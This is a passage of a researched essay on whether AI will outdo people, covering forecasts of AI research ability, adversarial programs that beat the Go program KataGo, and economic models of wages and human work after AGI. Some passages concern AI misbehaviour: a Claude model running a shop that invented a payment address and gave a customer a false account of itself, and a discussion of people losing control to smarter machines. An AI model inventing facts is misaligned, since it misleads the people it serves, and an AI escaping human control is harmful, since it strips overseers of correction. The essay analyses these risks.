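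Naam, a critic of fast AI forecasts, calculates from such data that the 80% horizon for real research work is only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR compares models with newcomers, and an expert may be up to ten times as fast. Naam attributes the rest to the messiness of real work. His exact ratios are somewhat uncertain, because they compare company data with an extrapolation and the OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder ones, the figures understate progress.

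The models seem weakest at judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better on the one paper it tried. Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors had their own answers for comparison, but METR's November tests also suggest that judgement is a weakness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

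A plausible cause of this pattern is that reinforcement learning needs feedback on each attempt. A program can check a proof or a piece of code within seconds, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was worth taking. That is a reason to expect judgement to improve more slowly than mathematics, but not to stop improving. OpenAI's researchers told the company that people came up with most of the key ideas behind its latest models, but one of them doubted that this advantage would last long.

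AI may also be speeding up its own improvement, as Hawking expected. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models now improve at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the acceleration comes from using AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned its measure might exaggerate the gain, and that Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report. Naam cites economists who think higher spending explains much of the acceleration. The shortfalls of late 2026 are real, but it would be rash to plan a career or a defence on the assumption that they will last.

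### How people beat superhuman Go programs

Even where machines have been far ahead for years, people have found ways to beat them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacking program practised against a fixed copy of KataGo until it won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo had enough computing time to outplay any human. Amateurs, however, beat the attacking program easily. It won against KataGo by letting it build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones.

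People could learn the trick. *Man beats machine at Go in human victory over AI* (*Financial Times*, 2023) reports that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. KataGo beats the amateur when he plays normally, the amateur beats the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo, so even within one board game, players can't all be ranked in a single order.

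Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One trained KataGo on positions that contained the trap, another put it through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and the third replaced the type of neural network. Some stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91% of games against the first defence, 81% against the second and 78% against the third, mostly with new versions of the same trap. If programmers cannot fix a known weakness in a game with simple rules, AI systems with much broader tasks probably have weaknesses too.

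These wins show that a machine can be better than people on average without being better in every situation. They are much weaker evidence that people could outwit a superior machine when it mattered, because a second machine found the flaw by playing an enormous number of games against a copy of the first that never learned from its defeats. Someone who faced a hostile system only once, or a system that changed after each loss, would not have that chance to practise.

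### Thinking as the last refuge

In *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), the historian Yuval Noah Harari gives a reason why being outdone mentally might hurt workers more than being outdone physically did. People have two kinds of ability, physical and cognitive. When machines took over heavy physical work, people moved into jobs that depended on thinking. If machines now outdo them at thinking too, Harari knows of no third kind of ability in which people would be sure to keep an edge.

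The history is only partly right. Many people who left farm work went to factories, kitchens, building sites and hospital wards, where they used their hands and eyes at least as much as their reasoning. Machines have taken over muscle but not dexterity, so for now people who lose mental work may be able to move into manual work, as a translator could by retraining as an electrician. That would take her years, other translators would be doing the same, and robot hands may improve in the meantime. Still, Harari's argument holds only if machines outdo people in both physical and mental work, which they have not done.

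It is also doubtful that cognition should be treated as one field. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call today's models "jagged" because they perform at expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, describes what happened when Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop. The model invented an address for payments, sold metal cubes at a loss, and told a customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Newer models may well run a shop better, but the unevenness suggests that people could keep a place in mental work by deciding what is worth doing and checking whether the machines have done it.

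It is unclear how many people such a refuge could hold. By mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen. When the company asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, and the respondents work on AI and presumably like it. But their answers show how a team can still need human judgement while needing far fewer people.

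Harari's remaining premise, that no third field is known, is weak evidence that none exists, because hardly anyone in 1800 could have listed the jobs of 1950. Those jobs did, however, all need a body or a mind. A better candidate for a third field is work that buyers want done by a person because they value the human involvement, however well a machine could do it. The argument also assumes that workers need an edge over machines to earn a living, which is a claim about economics, not ability.

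Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the comparison itself. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024) she recalls asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". She thinks that the most ordinary person does vastly more than the most powerful AI system, and that talk of superhuman machines encourages people to value human agency less.

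Vallor is surely right that worth does not depend on performance. Nobody thought less of Kasparov's life after he lost to Deep Blue in 1997, and no test in mathematics or persuasion measures whether a machine can feel anything. But wages do not depend on a person's worth, and an employer can fully respect a translator and still stop paying her. Vallor's point is more relevant to what a society owes people who can no longer earn, since on her view they would have lost none of their claim to it.

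### The gorilla problem

The other reason to think that the mental lead matters more is that people could lose control to more intelligent machines. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether people could keep their autonomy beside machines that were substantially more intelligent than they are. He calls this the gorilla problem. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people choose to do, because people are more intelligent.

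In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, the economics writer Smith (2026) describes being accidentally bitten on the finger by his pet rabbit. He needed some ointment and a plaster, but a tiger would have killed him. People mostly keep pets they can restrain. Smith thinks they are about to spend the rest of their lives beside something they cannot restrain because of its intelligence, just as they could not restrain a tiger because of its strength.

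Both stories reflect how a clever creature can direct a stronger one, as a rider directs a horse, while the reverse seldom lasts. People could therefore live with stronger machines as long as they remained better at planning. If they lost that lead too, it is hard to say what they could rely on instead.

People control animals through intelligence, but not only through individual intelligence. Being smarter does little to protect an unarmed person alone with a tiger. Fences, rifles and wardens protect people from tigers, and these exist because many people shared what they knew over many generations. To control people as people control tigers, a machine would therefore have to outdo organised societies, not just any one person. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so because machines have already learned from the written record of that shared knowledge, and their owners can run many copies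 at once.

Smith concedes that there is no single measure of intelligence. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that AI capability has no proper scale. A degree Celsius is always the same size, he notes, but a point on a benchmark may reflect a small step in ability or a large one. Test scores can therefore rank models without showing how far apart they are, so nobody can say when machines will be as far above people as people are above gorillas.

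The lack of an agreed scale for comparing machines with people does not remove the problem. There is no such scale for people and gorillas either, and that does not make gorillas any safer. The danger depends on who leads in the abilities that bring control, such as planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. A machine that runs a shop badly may be harmless, or it may still be very good at these things. At present machines appear to lead in persuasion, while people still lead in judgement over long projects.

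The weakest premise is that control follows cleverness. Claude outpaced Alpöge at mathematics, but Alpöge directed the project. When he believed he had the proof, he wrote to Anthropic's chief executive to ask whether he could announce it, because the company was about to list its shares. At each step, whoever had the authority made the decision, regardless of ability. People also build the machines, train them and supply their electricity, advantages that gorillas never had over people. Russell's own proposal relies on these advantages, since he wants designers to make machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to defer to them.

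But authority is useful only to someone who can judge what they are approving. The physicists who accepted the Yang–Mills result said of the model's written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it, and the mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Mathematicians can accept this because a simple, trustworthy program checks each step. Nobody has such a program for a budget or a military plan. A minister whose adviser reasons far beyond her would have to trust the advice or give up its benefits, and if the adviser is also more persuasive than any human expert, she may struggle to refuse it.

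Some writers answer that machines would be unfit to lead. Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, argues that only creatures with a central nervous system can feel pain and love, and so only they can fully grasp how their actions affect others. He offers little support for his claim that no machine could ever have such feelings. Even if he is right, his argument is about who ought to be in charge, and machines that are unfit to lead could still end up in charge. He also compares a machine's imitation of empathy to a psychopath's. If that comparison holds, it would be more alarming for machines to be cleverer than people.

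Machines' mental advantage matters more for control than their physical advantage, although the two may matter about equally for wages. A crane can lift more than any person, but that gives its driver no reason to let it choose what to lift. If a system had better judgement than its owner, the owner would have a reason to defer to it on every decision.

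## Whether people can earn a living beside machines that do everything better

In 1817, David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them produces everything with less labour than the other. The same reasoning applies to a person and a machine, which gives economists a reason to doubt Harari's assumption that workers must be better than machines at something. But it doesn't determine how much the person earns, and the economists who have modelled a world with AGI disagree mainly about that.

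### Trading with a better worker

Suppose that in an hour an AI with a robot body can make 100 designs or cook 50 meals, while a person can make one design or cook five meals. The AI has an absolute advantage in both because it produces more of either per hour. But the AI gives up two designs for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a fifth of a design. The person has a comparative advantage in cooking because she gives up less to do it.

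Now suppose the person and the AI's owner trade one meal for one design. In an hour the person can cook five meals and swap them for five designs, instead of making only one herself. The owner gains too, because the AI would have needed six minutes to cook those five meals and can make ten designs in that time. The owner hands over five designs and keeps the other five. Any exchange rate between a fifth of a design and two designs per meal leaves both better off.

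So people can still trade even if they are worse at everything. But the example has only one AI. If the owner can copy it, he'll compare the person's wage with the cost of more machine time. Her hour of cooking replaces 5/50, or a tenth, of an AI-hour, so nobody will pay her more than a tenth of what an AI-hour costs. If an AI-hour costs $1, she can earn at most $0.10 an hour. If AI is so scarce that an hour costs $500, she can earn up to $50. Her comparative advantage, which determines the job she should do, is the same in both cases, but the most she can earn from that job depends on the price of machine time.

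### Whether compute will stay expensive

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at every task but still thinks that most people could have well-paid jobs. He thinks machine time could stay expensive because AI, unlike people, needs compute, and the world has only so much of it at any time.

In his example, a certain amount of compute produces $1,000 of value when used for an hour of a doctor's work, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same compute would produce $2,000 if used for electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would therefore produce $1,000 less, so the patient sees the human doctor, even though the AI would produce five times as much value as a doctor.

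Smith denies that cheaper computing would undo this. He argues that more AI makes society richer and increases how much it wants done, so the value of AI's best uses keeps rising. This step is doubtful, because owners will put compute to its most valuable uses first and move on to less valuable ones as they acquire more. Once they have enough for all the $2,000 engineering jobs, the next hour of compute may go to a $1,000 medical appointment, putting AI in competition with the human doctor. Demand might grow fast enough to prevent this, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that it will.

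One of Newman's practical objections in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* is that less skilled workers waste materials. In the cooking example, suppose each meal uses $2 of ingredients. When an AI-hour costs $1, the AI's time adds only two cents to a meal, so a cook who spoils just 1% more food than the AI is not worth hiring even if she works for nothing. When an AI-hour costs $500, its time adds $10 to a meal, and the same waste lowers the most she could earn only from $50 an hour to $49.90.

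Newman's point about overheads is harder to answer. An hour of the person's cooking saves the AI six minutes. If the AI has to spend those six minutes instructing her and checking the food, nothing is left to pay her with, however much an hour of the AI's time costs. Newman also doubts that people could retrain fast enough if the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage kept changing.

The two men then argued by email. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Newman asked why someone who cared only about wealth would spend anything on feeding and housing people, when farmland could hold solar panels and the electricity that lights homes could power the construction of more chip factories. Smith did not dispute the logic, and compared it to the textbook case in which one person is born owning everything and everyone else starves. He hoped that something other than energy would limit the supply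 of chips, and cited as evidence Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But when Newman objected that the world would presumably keep building factories, Smith agreed.

Smith and Newman ended up with similar views. If something limits the amount of AI but not the number of people, people should have plenty of work. Newman doubts that such a limit will arise naturally, but a government could create one by capping the electricity that data centres use. It could also share out the wealth so that people didn't need jobs. Without a limit or shared wealth, many people could become destitute. Many readers had taken Smith's essay as reassurance about markets. When he republished it in 2026, he stressed that he had only called good jobs possible, wrote that the real economic danger was AI taking the land and energy that people need, and made a case for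 regulating data centres.

### More workers on the same land

Matthew Barnett builds that danger into a model in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. A subsistence wage is the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive. Barnett uses a standard formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function, in which output (Y) depends on labour (L), capital such as buildings and machines (K), and the level of technology (A):

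Y = A × L^a × K^b

The exponents a and b are positive and add up to 1 or less. They measure how strongly output responds to each input. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals what one more worker would add to output:

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

Because a is less than 1, the exponent on labour is negative here, so more labour lowers the wage. More capital or better technology raises it. Barnett counts AGIs as labour, since by definition they can do any job a person can.

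Suppose that a is 0.6 and b is 0.3. If AIs multiply the labour force by 100 and nothing else changes, wages fall to 16% of their old level. If capital also grows 100-fold, wages fall only to 63%, and a 1.6-fold improvement in technology restores them. Without better technology, wages don't fully recover because a and b add up to only 0.9. The remaining 0.1 represents land and other inputs that investment cannot increase, so each worker has less of them to work with. If a and b added up to 1, the growth in capital would be enough to restore wages.

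The speed of any wage collapse therefore depends heavily on how fast capital grows. With the same exponents, in a country where wages are twenty times subsistence, a labour force about 1,800 times as large would bring wages down to subsistence if capital stayed fixed. If capital kept pace while technology stood still, labour and capital would both have to grow about ten trillion-fold. A sudden crash thus requires AI workers to multiply much faster than the factories, roads and power lines they use. Barnett thinks this is plausible because the world's compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be very hard. But he also expects AGIs to speed up construction and research, perhaps enough to raise wages for many years.

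He is pessimistic about the long run because technology has limits. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Innovation must eventually slow, and land and energy would then hold back output, as farmland did for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution.

In that earlier economy, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and the resulting shortage of labor pushed wages back up. AGIs would remove this floor. They need energy instead of food, and if they do more work than a person with the same energy, wages could settle at a level that sustains a machine but not a person.

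Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. He calls these guesses, and the model's equations don't produce a date. The odds also reflect factors outside the model, such as laws that protect human workers.

A better machine makes human work more valuable as long as it leaves some of the work to people. Power looms, trains and automatic telephone exchanges all replaced workers, yet wages rose, and a power loom still needed someone to tend it. One could object that AI is also a machine, so it counts as capital, and more capital raises wages in Barnett's own equation. But an AGI, as Barnett defines it, needs nobody, so it competes with people for work. The objection is therefore a stronger reason for optimism about the years before AGI than about the years after it.

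An economy could produce more than ever while people could not afford food. Firms would still need customers, but these could be the owners of machines and other firms that wanted more machines. Voters would have good reason to prevent such an economy. Low wages also would not have to mean poverty. Barnett is broadly optimistic about how people will live, because they may have income from investments, government payments or charity.

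### Horses and people

Horses are the usual example of workers that lost their living despite having a comparative advantage, since they were still relatively good at pulling things after the motor vehicle arrived. Smith explains that their food was becoming cheaper, but city land for stables and the time of the people who looked after them had more profitable uses. He sees energy as the resource that people and AI might compete for in the same way.

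AI's lead over people varies greatly from task to task, whereas engines outdid horses by a similar margin at nearly everything people kept horses for. In the cooking example, AI's lead is 100 to one in design but only ten to one in cooking. When the lead varies, a growing number of AIs can raise the amount a person produces, because her work frees machines for whatever they do best. But she earns less if machines make meals so plentiful that the price falls faster than her output rises. The contrast with horses is also imperfect, because horses could do things no engine could, such as graze, breed and find their own way home. Engines still replaced horses because factories could make engines cheaply in large numbers.

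Unlike horses, people can also use new technology. A farm worker with a tractor produces far more than one with a plough. This largely explains why two centuries of automation have raised wages. The ability to use machines will keep helping workers as long as a tractor does better with a driver than without one, which would no longer be true if an AGI could drive as well as any farmer.

The most lasting difference between people and horses is that people can own the machines. People who grow rich from the machines may also choose to spend some of the money on things other people make.

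Over the past three centuries, wages rose even as population growth, transport and global communications exposed ordinary workers to hundreds of millions of additional human competitors, many of them more skilled. But each of those competitors took about twenty years to raise, and they all needed food, houses and haircuts, which gave other people work. An AI takes minutes to copy and needs electricity and chips instead.

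### Wages tied to compute

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out in more detail what would be left for people to do. He assumes that AGI can do every kind of work, including physical and social work, if it has enough compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He does not assume that AGI is cheap, so some work might take so much compute that it makes more sense to leave it to people. Restrepo discloses that he sits on an economic advisory council of Anthropic.

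He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, feeding people and scientific research, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Otherwise its price rises without limit. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. He suggests hospitality, crafts and design as examples, and possibly academic economics.

In this model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them. This seems to contradict Ricardo's case for specialisation, under which AI might make the bread and people the wine. Restrepo's slides on the model, *We Wont Be Missed*, explain why this division of labour would break down. The supply of bread would grow with compute, while the supply of wine would be limited to what people could make. If growth needs both, a society with vast amounts of bread and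 hardly any wine would do better to move some compute into wine. People could still make wine, but they would have to sell it at the price of machine-made wine.

The resulting wage follows the same rule as in the cooking example. An hour of someone's work is worth the compute that a machine would need to replace it, and she earns most in the job that takes the most compute to replace. In the long run, when all work is bottleneck work, output is

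output = A × (machine compute + compute equivalent of all human work)

where A is now the output that one unit of compute produces. Before AGI, machines and people multiply each other's output, so more machines make each worker more valuable. In the long-run formula they merely add to each other. Doubling the machines nearly doubles output once they do most of the work, but it does nothing for wages.

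This limit also applies to supplementary work. If people doing it earned more than the cost of the compute that could replace them, machines would take their jobs. Restrepo therefore expects such work to offer stable jobs but not rising pay.

The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers instead of owners of capital, then approaches zero even if nobody's wage falls. Restrepo cites an estimate that the world's computers could one day perform 10^54 operations a second, which would make the work of billions of human brains negligible by comparison. His figures suggest that this point is far off. He puts a brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the computers of 2025 at about 10^21. Eight billion brains would then have between 80,000 and eight million times the computers' capacity, which would have to double 16 to 23 times to match them. Better software could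 bring the date much closer, since a machine needn't imitate a whole brain to do someone's job.

Wages can rise even as workers' share of output falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that further automation would have both effects in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries. It attributes 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to a declining labour share. That evidence comes from a period when machines still left people a great deal to do, so it is of little use for predicting wages in an economy with AGI.

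In another version of Restrepo's model, machines do research, so technology keeps improving and multiplies all output, including the part that comes from human work. His equation implies that wages would keep rising, though more slowly than output. Compute would also become ever more valuable, as Smith hoped, which doesn't happen in the simpler version.

### Whether workers would gain

Restrepo's most hopeful result is that workers as a group would earn at least as much after AGI as they did before it. To prove this, he imagines moving a representative 1% of workers to a zone without AGI, where they work exactly as people did before. They would produce output worth their old wages there, while the rest of the economy would lose output worth their wages under AGI. A competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its resources, so the move cannot increase the total. Their wages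 under AGI must therefore be at least as high as their old ones.

Restrepo acknowledges that the argument holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Otherwise, as Barnett argues, the people in the zone would also need resources such as farmland, and would have to outbid whoever wanted it for data centres. Restrepo replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, income from wages and land together would still rise. But a worker who owned no land might not gain from that rise.

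In *Discussion*, the published response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the gains to workers "much less assured". They point out that the proof compares full automation with no automation, whereas people today live with partial automation. Some workers now earn a premium because no machine can do an essential part of their job. Autor and Thompson have found that wages tend to fall when automation mostly takes over workers' most expert tasks.

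Restrepo's account of the transition supports this criticism. If a shortage of compute limits automation, total wages rise smoothly and people have time to move between jobs. If the limit is instead a lack of software that can do the job, machines may take over a task almost as soon as someone works out how to automate it. Wages can then drop suddenly, even for workers as a whole, while workers whose jobs can't yet be automated earn a temporary premium. Fortune (2026) judges that the present looks more like this second case, and compares the premium to the high pay of electricians who build data centres. Once machines can do every task a group of workers can do, the premium disappears and those workers earn only the value of the compute their work saves.

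Thompson and colleagues also question the assumption that compute will keep growing. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year in 1994–2003 but by only 4% a year in 2015–2018. Better algorithms made up for much of this slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. If both kinds of progress slow, more computing will cost more money, and firms may keep people in jobs that machines could do. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision can already perform, employing people will remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year.

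One of their examples is out of date. They suggested that AI might need many orders of magnitude more compute to match people on tests of unfamiliar reasoning, because the best model scored 16% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra was doing well on the test's successor, ARC-AGI-3. The economic point still holds, because a machine that can do a job may cost more than the person who does it now.

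### If physical work stays expensive

Robot hands are hard to build, so people may still be able to earn a living from physical work. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) divides work into mental and physical tasks and assumes that physical ones take vastly more compute to automate. If machines can never do some essential physical task, workers keep a fixed share of national income however much compute there is. In Bara's example that share is half, because he gives mental and physical work equal weight in output. Workers can also keep a share if compute stops growing too soon. But if machines can do all the essential physical work given enough compute, and compute keeps growing, the labour share still goes to zero, just later.

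Physical tasks probably don't require infinite compute, since people do all of them with finite brains. A long delay before machines can match people at them is more plausible, and Bara uses a numerical example to illustrate how long it might be. He supposes that replacing an hour of mental work takes 10^14 computing operations and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10^21. He also assumes that the world's computers can initially perform 10^22 operations a year, that this capacity grows by about 22% a year, and that people work a billion hours a year. On these figures, machines would have enough compute to match human mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92.

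At least one of these inputs appears to be wrong. Earlier in the paper, Bara gives the capacity of the world's AI computers as 10^22, in the unit that normally means operations per second, and Restrepo's similar figure of 10^21 is stated per second. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the yearly figure should be about 3 × 10^29. The other problem is that a billion hours is the work of only 500,000 full-time workers, as Bara notes. The table shows how the dates change with a world workforce of about 3.5 billion people, each working 2,000 hours a year.

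| Version of Bara's example | Compute matches mental work | Compute matches physical work |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 11.5 years | 92 years |
| Compute corrected | at once | 6 years |
| Workforce corrected | 56 years | 136 years |
| Both corrected | at once | 50 years |

The corrected date for physical work is still a weak forecast. If compute doubled every year instead of growing by 22%, the 50 years would shrink to about 14. Bara also cites a range of 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second for physical tasks, which at his 22% growth rate gives 22 to 56 years.

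On the corrected figures, the computers of 2025 already had enough capacity to do all the world's mental work, yet they were not doing it. Either Bara's estimate of the computing needed for an hour of mental work is much too low, or machines lacked the right software. The second explanation fits the failures of judgement that persisted in late 2026, and it would mean that wages are more likely to drop suddenly than to adjust smoothly.

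Bara's table also shows the labour share falling to zero by year 100, which is too soon even on his own figures. When compute matches human physical work, automating that work is only just becoming worthwhile, and by Restrepo's formula people still earn half of all income. At year 100 they would earn about 17%. Under the corrected figures, too, physical workers' income would decline over decades instead of ending on a particular date.

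### What stays scarce, and who owns it

The models differ mainly in what stays scarce. Workers do well in Smith's model because compute is scarce, and in Bara's because capable hands are scarce. In Barnett's model, land and energy run short instead, and wages fall.

Given the state of robotics, Bara's assumption is reasonable for the next decade or so. Over a longer period, Barnett and Newman probably have the stronger argument. Making chips takes materials, energy and labour. If AGI can supply the labour, including for building chip factories, the cost of compute should fall towards the cost of its materials and energy. Little would then prevent machines from competing with people for land and power, unless governments set limits. But Barnett's model also allows for many years of rising wages before that happens, and a forecast for 2125 deserves very little confidence.

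Ownership may matter more than wages in any of these cases. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income and pays 60 of them in wages. With AGI, it produces 1,000 and pays 70. Wages have risen by a sixth, while the labour share has fallen from 60% to 7%. A 7.5% tax on the other 930 units would raise about 70, enough to double workers' income. In an economy that rich, a small claim on the machines' output could support people whose work was worth almost nothing.

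People could hold such a claim in several ways. Restrepo mentions a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource like land and distributing the returns. In his emails to Newman, Smith proposed nationalising natural resources and paying the proceeds to everyone through a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from the state's oil wealth. He thought this would be easier than collective ownership of AI and would have the same effect in the long run. If land and energy turn out to be the resources that stay scarce, he is right to focus on them, because their owners would collect much of the income from machines.

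Someone who lives on dividends or a public income is safe only while governments and courts uphold her right to it, and with AGI they would have to keep doing so when the economy no longer needed her work. Workers today have bargaining power because, as Restrepo writes, the economy would collapse if half of them stopped working. With AGI, it would hardly be affected. Thompson and colleagues warn that the shareholders of AGI companies could gain overwhelming political power, and Epoch AI does not rule out that people will lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. Smith notes that his whole argument assumes that people own the AI, which would stop being true if AI successfully demanded ownership of itself.

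## Whether buyers will go on choosing human work

In the economists' wage models, nobody pays a worker more than it would cost to have a machine do the same job. That limit disappears if the buyer wants a person to do it, because no amount of machine time can substitute. Some people already buy hand-knitted jumpers, although machines knit faster and more evenly. If enough buyers felt this way about enough things, people could earn a good living even if machines were better at everything.

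Wanting something because a person made it is different from wanting it because people make it better. If a machine comes to cook better than a restaurant's chef, a diner who chose the restaurant for the quality of its cooking has a reason to leave, but one who wants a person to cook for her does not. Sales figures can't distinguish the two diners while the chef is still the better cook. Telling them apart requires varying what buyers know about the maker without changing the product.

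### An experiment with computer games

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did this in a small market for computer games. They recruited 1,025 Americans from an online research panel for three studies and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick an analysis that suits the results.

In the first study, 296 amateurs each designed three games by sending instructions to Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the code. They started from plain black-and-white games, one of which resembled Tetris, and had three rounds of changes to improve each one. For the AI-designed games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a single paragraph of instructions for the same coding model. It could not play the game or revise it, which put it at a disadvantage to the amateurs.

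The amateurs then became buyers. Each stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play someone else's game for at least a minute instead of the plain game it came from. A random draw set the price, and anyone whose maximum was higher got the game at that price. People therefore did best by stating what the game was worth to them. Designers received the amount their buyer had stated.

Buyers offered an average of $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for the amateurs'. Conlon and Schwardmann then had 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, make games in the same way, and asked 549 new buyers to judge games of all three types. The professionals' games also did worse than the AI's, which buyers rated as more fun, more polished and more creative.

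The designers had not expected this. Before seeing the AI's work, the amateurs predicted that their games would beat the AI's by 9 cents, and the professionals predicted a margin of 17 cents. They changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before they had played its game.

The AI may have led because it offered more ideas. Its paragraph averaged 235 words, while professionals wrote 89 words per game across all their messages and amateurs wrote 60. If that is the reason, a designer with a week might do much better than one with a few minutes. But people who had watched the AI design a game, and could have copied its approach, still made games that sold for less.

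To test whether buyers care who made a game, Conlon and Schwardmann told a random subset of them who had designed each one. The AI's lead was 6.8 cents among buyers who did not know and 6.0 cents among those who did, a difference that could easily be chance. In the third study, telling buyers that the human designer would receive their money made no detectable difference either. Buyers who were not told who had designed the games could not tell, on average giving the AI's games a 59% chance of having a human designer and the human games 58%.

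The studies could still have missed a small preference for human designers. In the first study alone, the AI's lead was about 12 cents without disclosure and 7.5 cents with it, though that difference too may be due to chance. A calculation from the published statistics for all the studies combined suggests that a preference worth six or seven cents a game could have gone undetected. But buyers who knew which games the AI had designed still offered more for them, so any such preference was too weak to make up for the difference in quality.

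The experiment covers only a small part of what people buy. The goods were minute-long games by strangers, and an AI had written the code for all of them, so buyers who care about handmade things could choose only between a person's ideas and a machine's. Conlon and Schwardmann are unsure whether the result extends to markets with stars, such as music and books, and they accept that buyers who knew the designer might behave differently. They expect the result to apply to the creative work that supports many mid-level jobs. That seems likely, since few people know or ask who drew the pictures on a cereal box.

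The designers would have lost satisfaction as well as money if the AI had replaced them. About 81% of the amateurs were at least moderately proud of their games, and on average they would have given up $0.41 to do a design task rather than skip it, partly because it might earn them money. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that national income would include the gain from the AI's better games but not the designers' lost satisfaction.

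### Where the person is the product

Spectators at an Olympic final want to know which person is fastest. A robot has now run 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt, but that doesn't change which person is fastest, just as a chess engine's victory doesn't change who is world champion. If a machine replaced a runner, spectators would be watching a different event. The same is largely true of a concert, if the audience comes to be in a room with a particular singer and not just to hear the song.

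Care is a mixed case. A hospital patient wants her dressing changed properly, which a machine might one day do better than a person, and she may also want the company of someone who cares how she is. That company is much harder for a machine to provide, but an insurer or health service often pays for her care and may decide to pay only for changing the dressing.

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects this kind of work to grow. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he calls it the relational sector, meaning goods and services that buyers value more because a human was involved. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and clergy, as well as artists and performers.

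His experimental evidence concerns exclusivity. In work with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product after learning that others, chosen at random, would be unable to buy it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. In a later experiment with Graelin Mandel, people bid 44% more for a human artist's print when it was the only copy instead of one of many, but only 21% more for an AI-generated print. Imas attributes the difference to people thinking of AI work as something a machine could always make again, however few copies exist.

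This result is compatible with the one from the games. Anyone can copy a computer game, and Conlon and Schwardmann did not offer exclusive ones. The 44% and 21% figures also measure what uniqueness adds, not whether people pay more for human art than for machine art when both are equally common. A human maker may therefore add value mainly to things that can be unique. But Conlon and Schwardmann cite earlier research in which people valued products more when they could see the human effort behind them, so the type of product probably matters too. None of these studies tested whether parents would pay extra for a human teacher if a machine taught better.

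Imas also mentions Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per shop. But the company brought back ceramic cups and good seats at the same time, and customers may just have wanted better service.

### How many people such demand could support

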